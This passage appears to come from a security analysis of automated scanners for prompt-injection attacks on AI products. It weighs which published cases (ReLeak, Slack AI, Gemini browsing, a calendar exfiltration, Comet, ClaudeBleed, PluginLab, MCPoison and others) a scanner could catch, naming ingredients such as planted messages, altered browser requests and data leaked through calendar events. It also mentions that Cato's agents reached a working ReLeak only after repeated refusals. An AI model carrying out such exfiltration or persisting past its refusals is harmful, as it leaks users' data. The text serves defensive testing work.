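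With seeded content alone, a scanner could find only two of the seven cases, because in the other five the reply isn't enough to show the harm. A scanner that could send the ReLeak email but had no server of its own would trigger the attack and might record a pass. Adding a server would let it find ReLeak and the leak through Gemini's browsing tool, which would go unrecognised without one.

The second account makes no difference by itself, because the attack on Slack AI also needs the planted message and the attack on PluginLab also needs an altered browser request. This result depends heavily on the sample, which has only two cases that need a second account. The second account would have mattered more if the sample had included the calendar attack that Miggo found, in which the stolen data appeared in an event the attacker could read.

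Even with all four additions, the scanner would not recognise the calendar invitation, the Comet attack or ClaudeBleed, because it would also have to check whether a window had opened, a comment had appeared or a file had been shared. The five cases still out of reach need a different kind of tool. PluginLab, BodySnatcher and Lilli need specially made web requests, while MCPoison and the LiteLLM releases need a program running on a prepared computer.

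"Findable" means only that the scanner has what a test needs. The scanner would still have to send the right words, and Cato's agents reached a working version of ReLeak only after repeated refusals. For CoSnitch, a scanner with a browser would have to work out which altered link to open.
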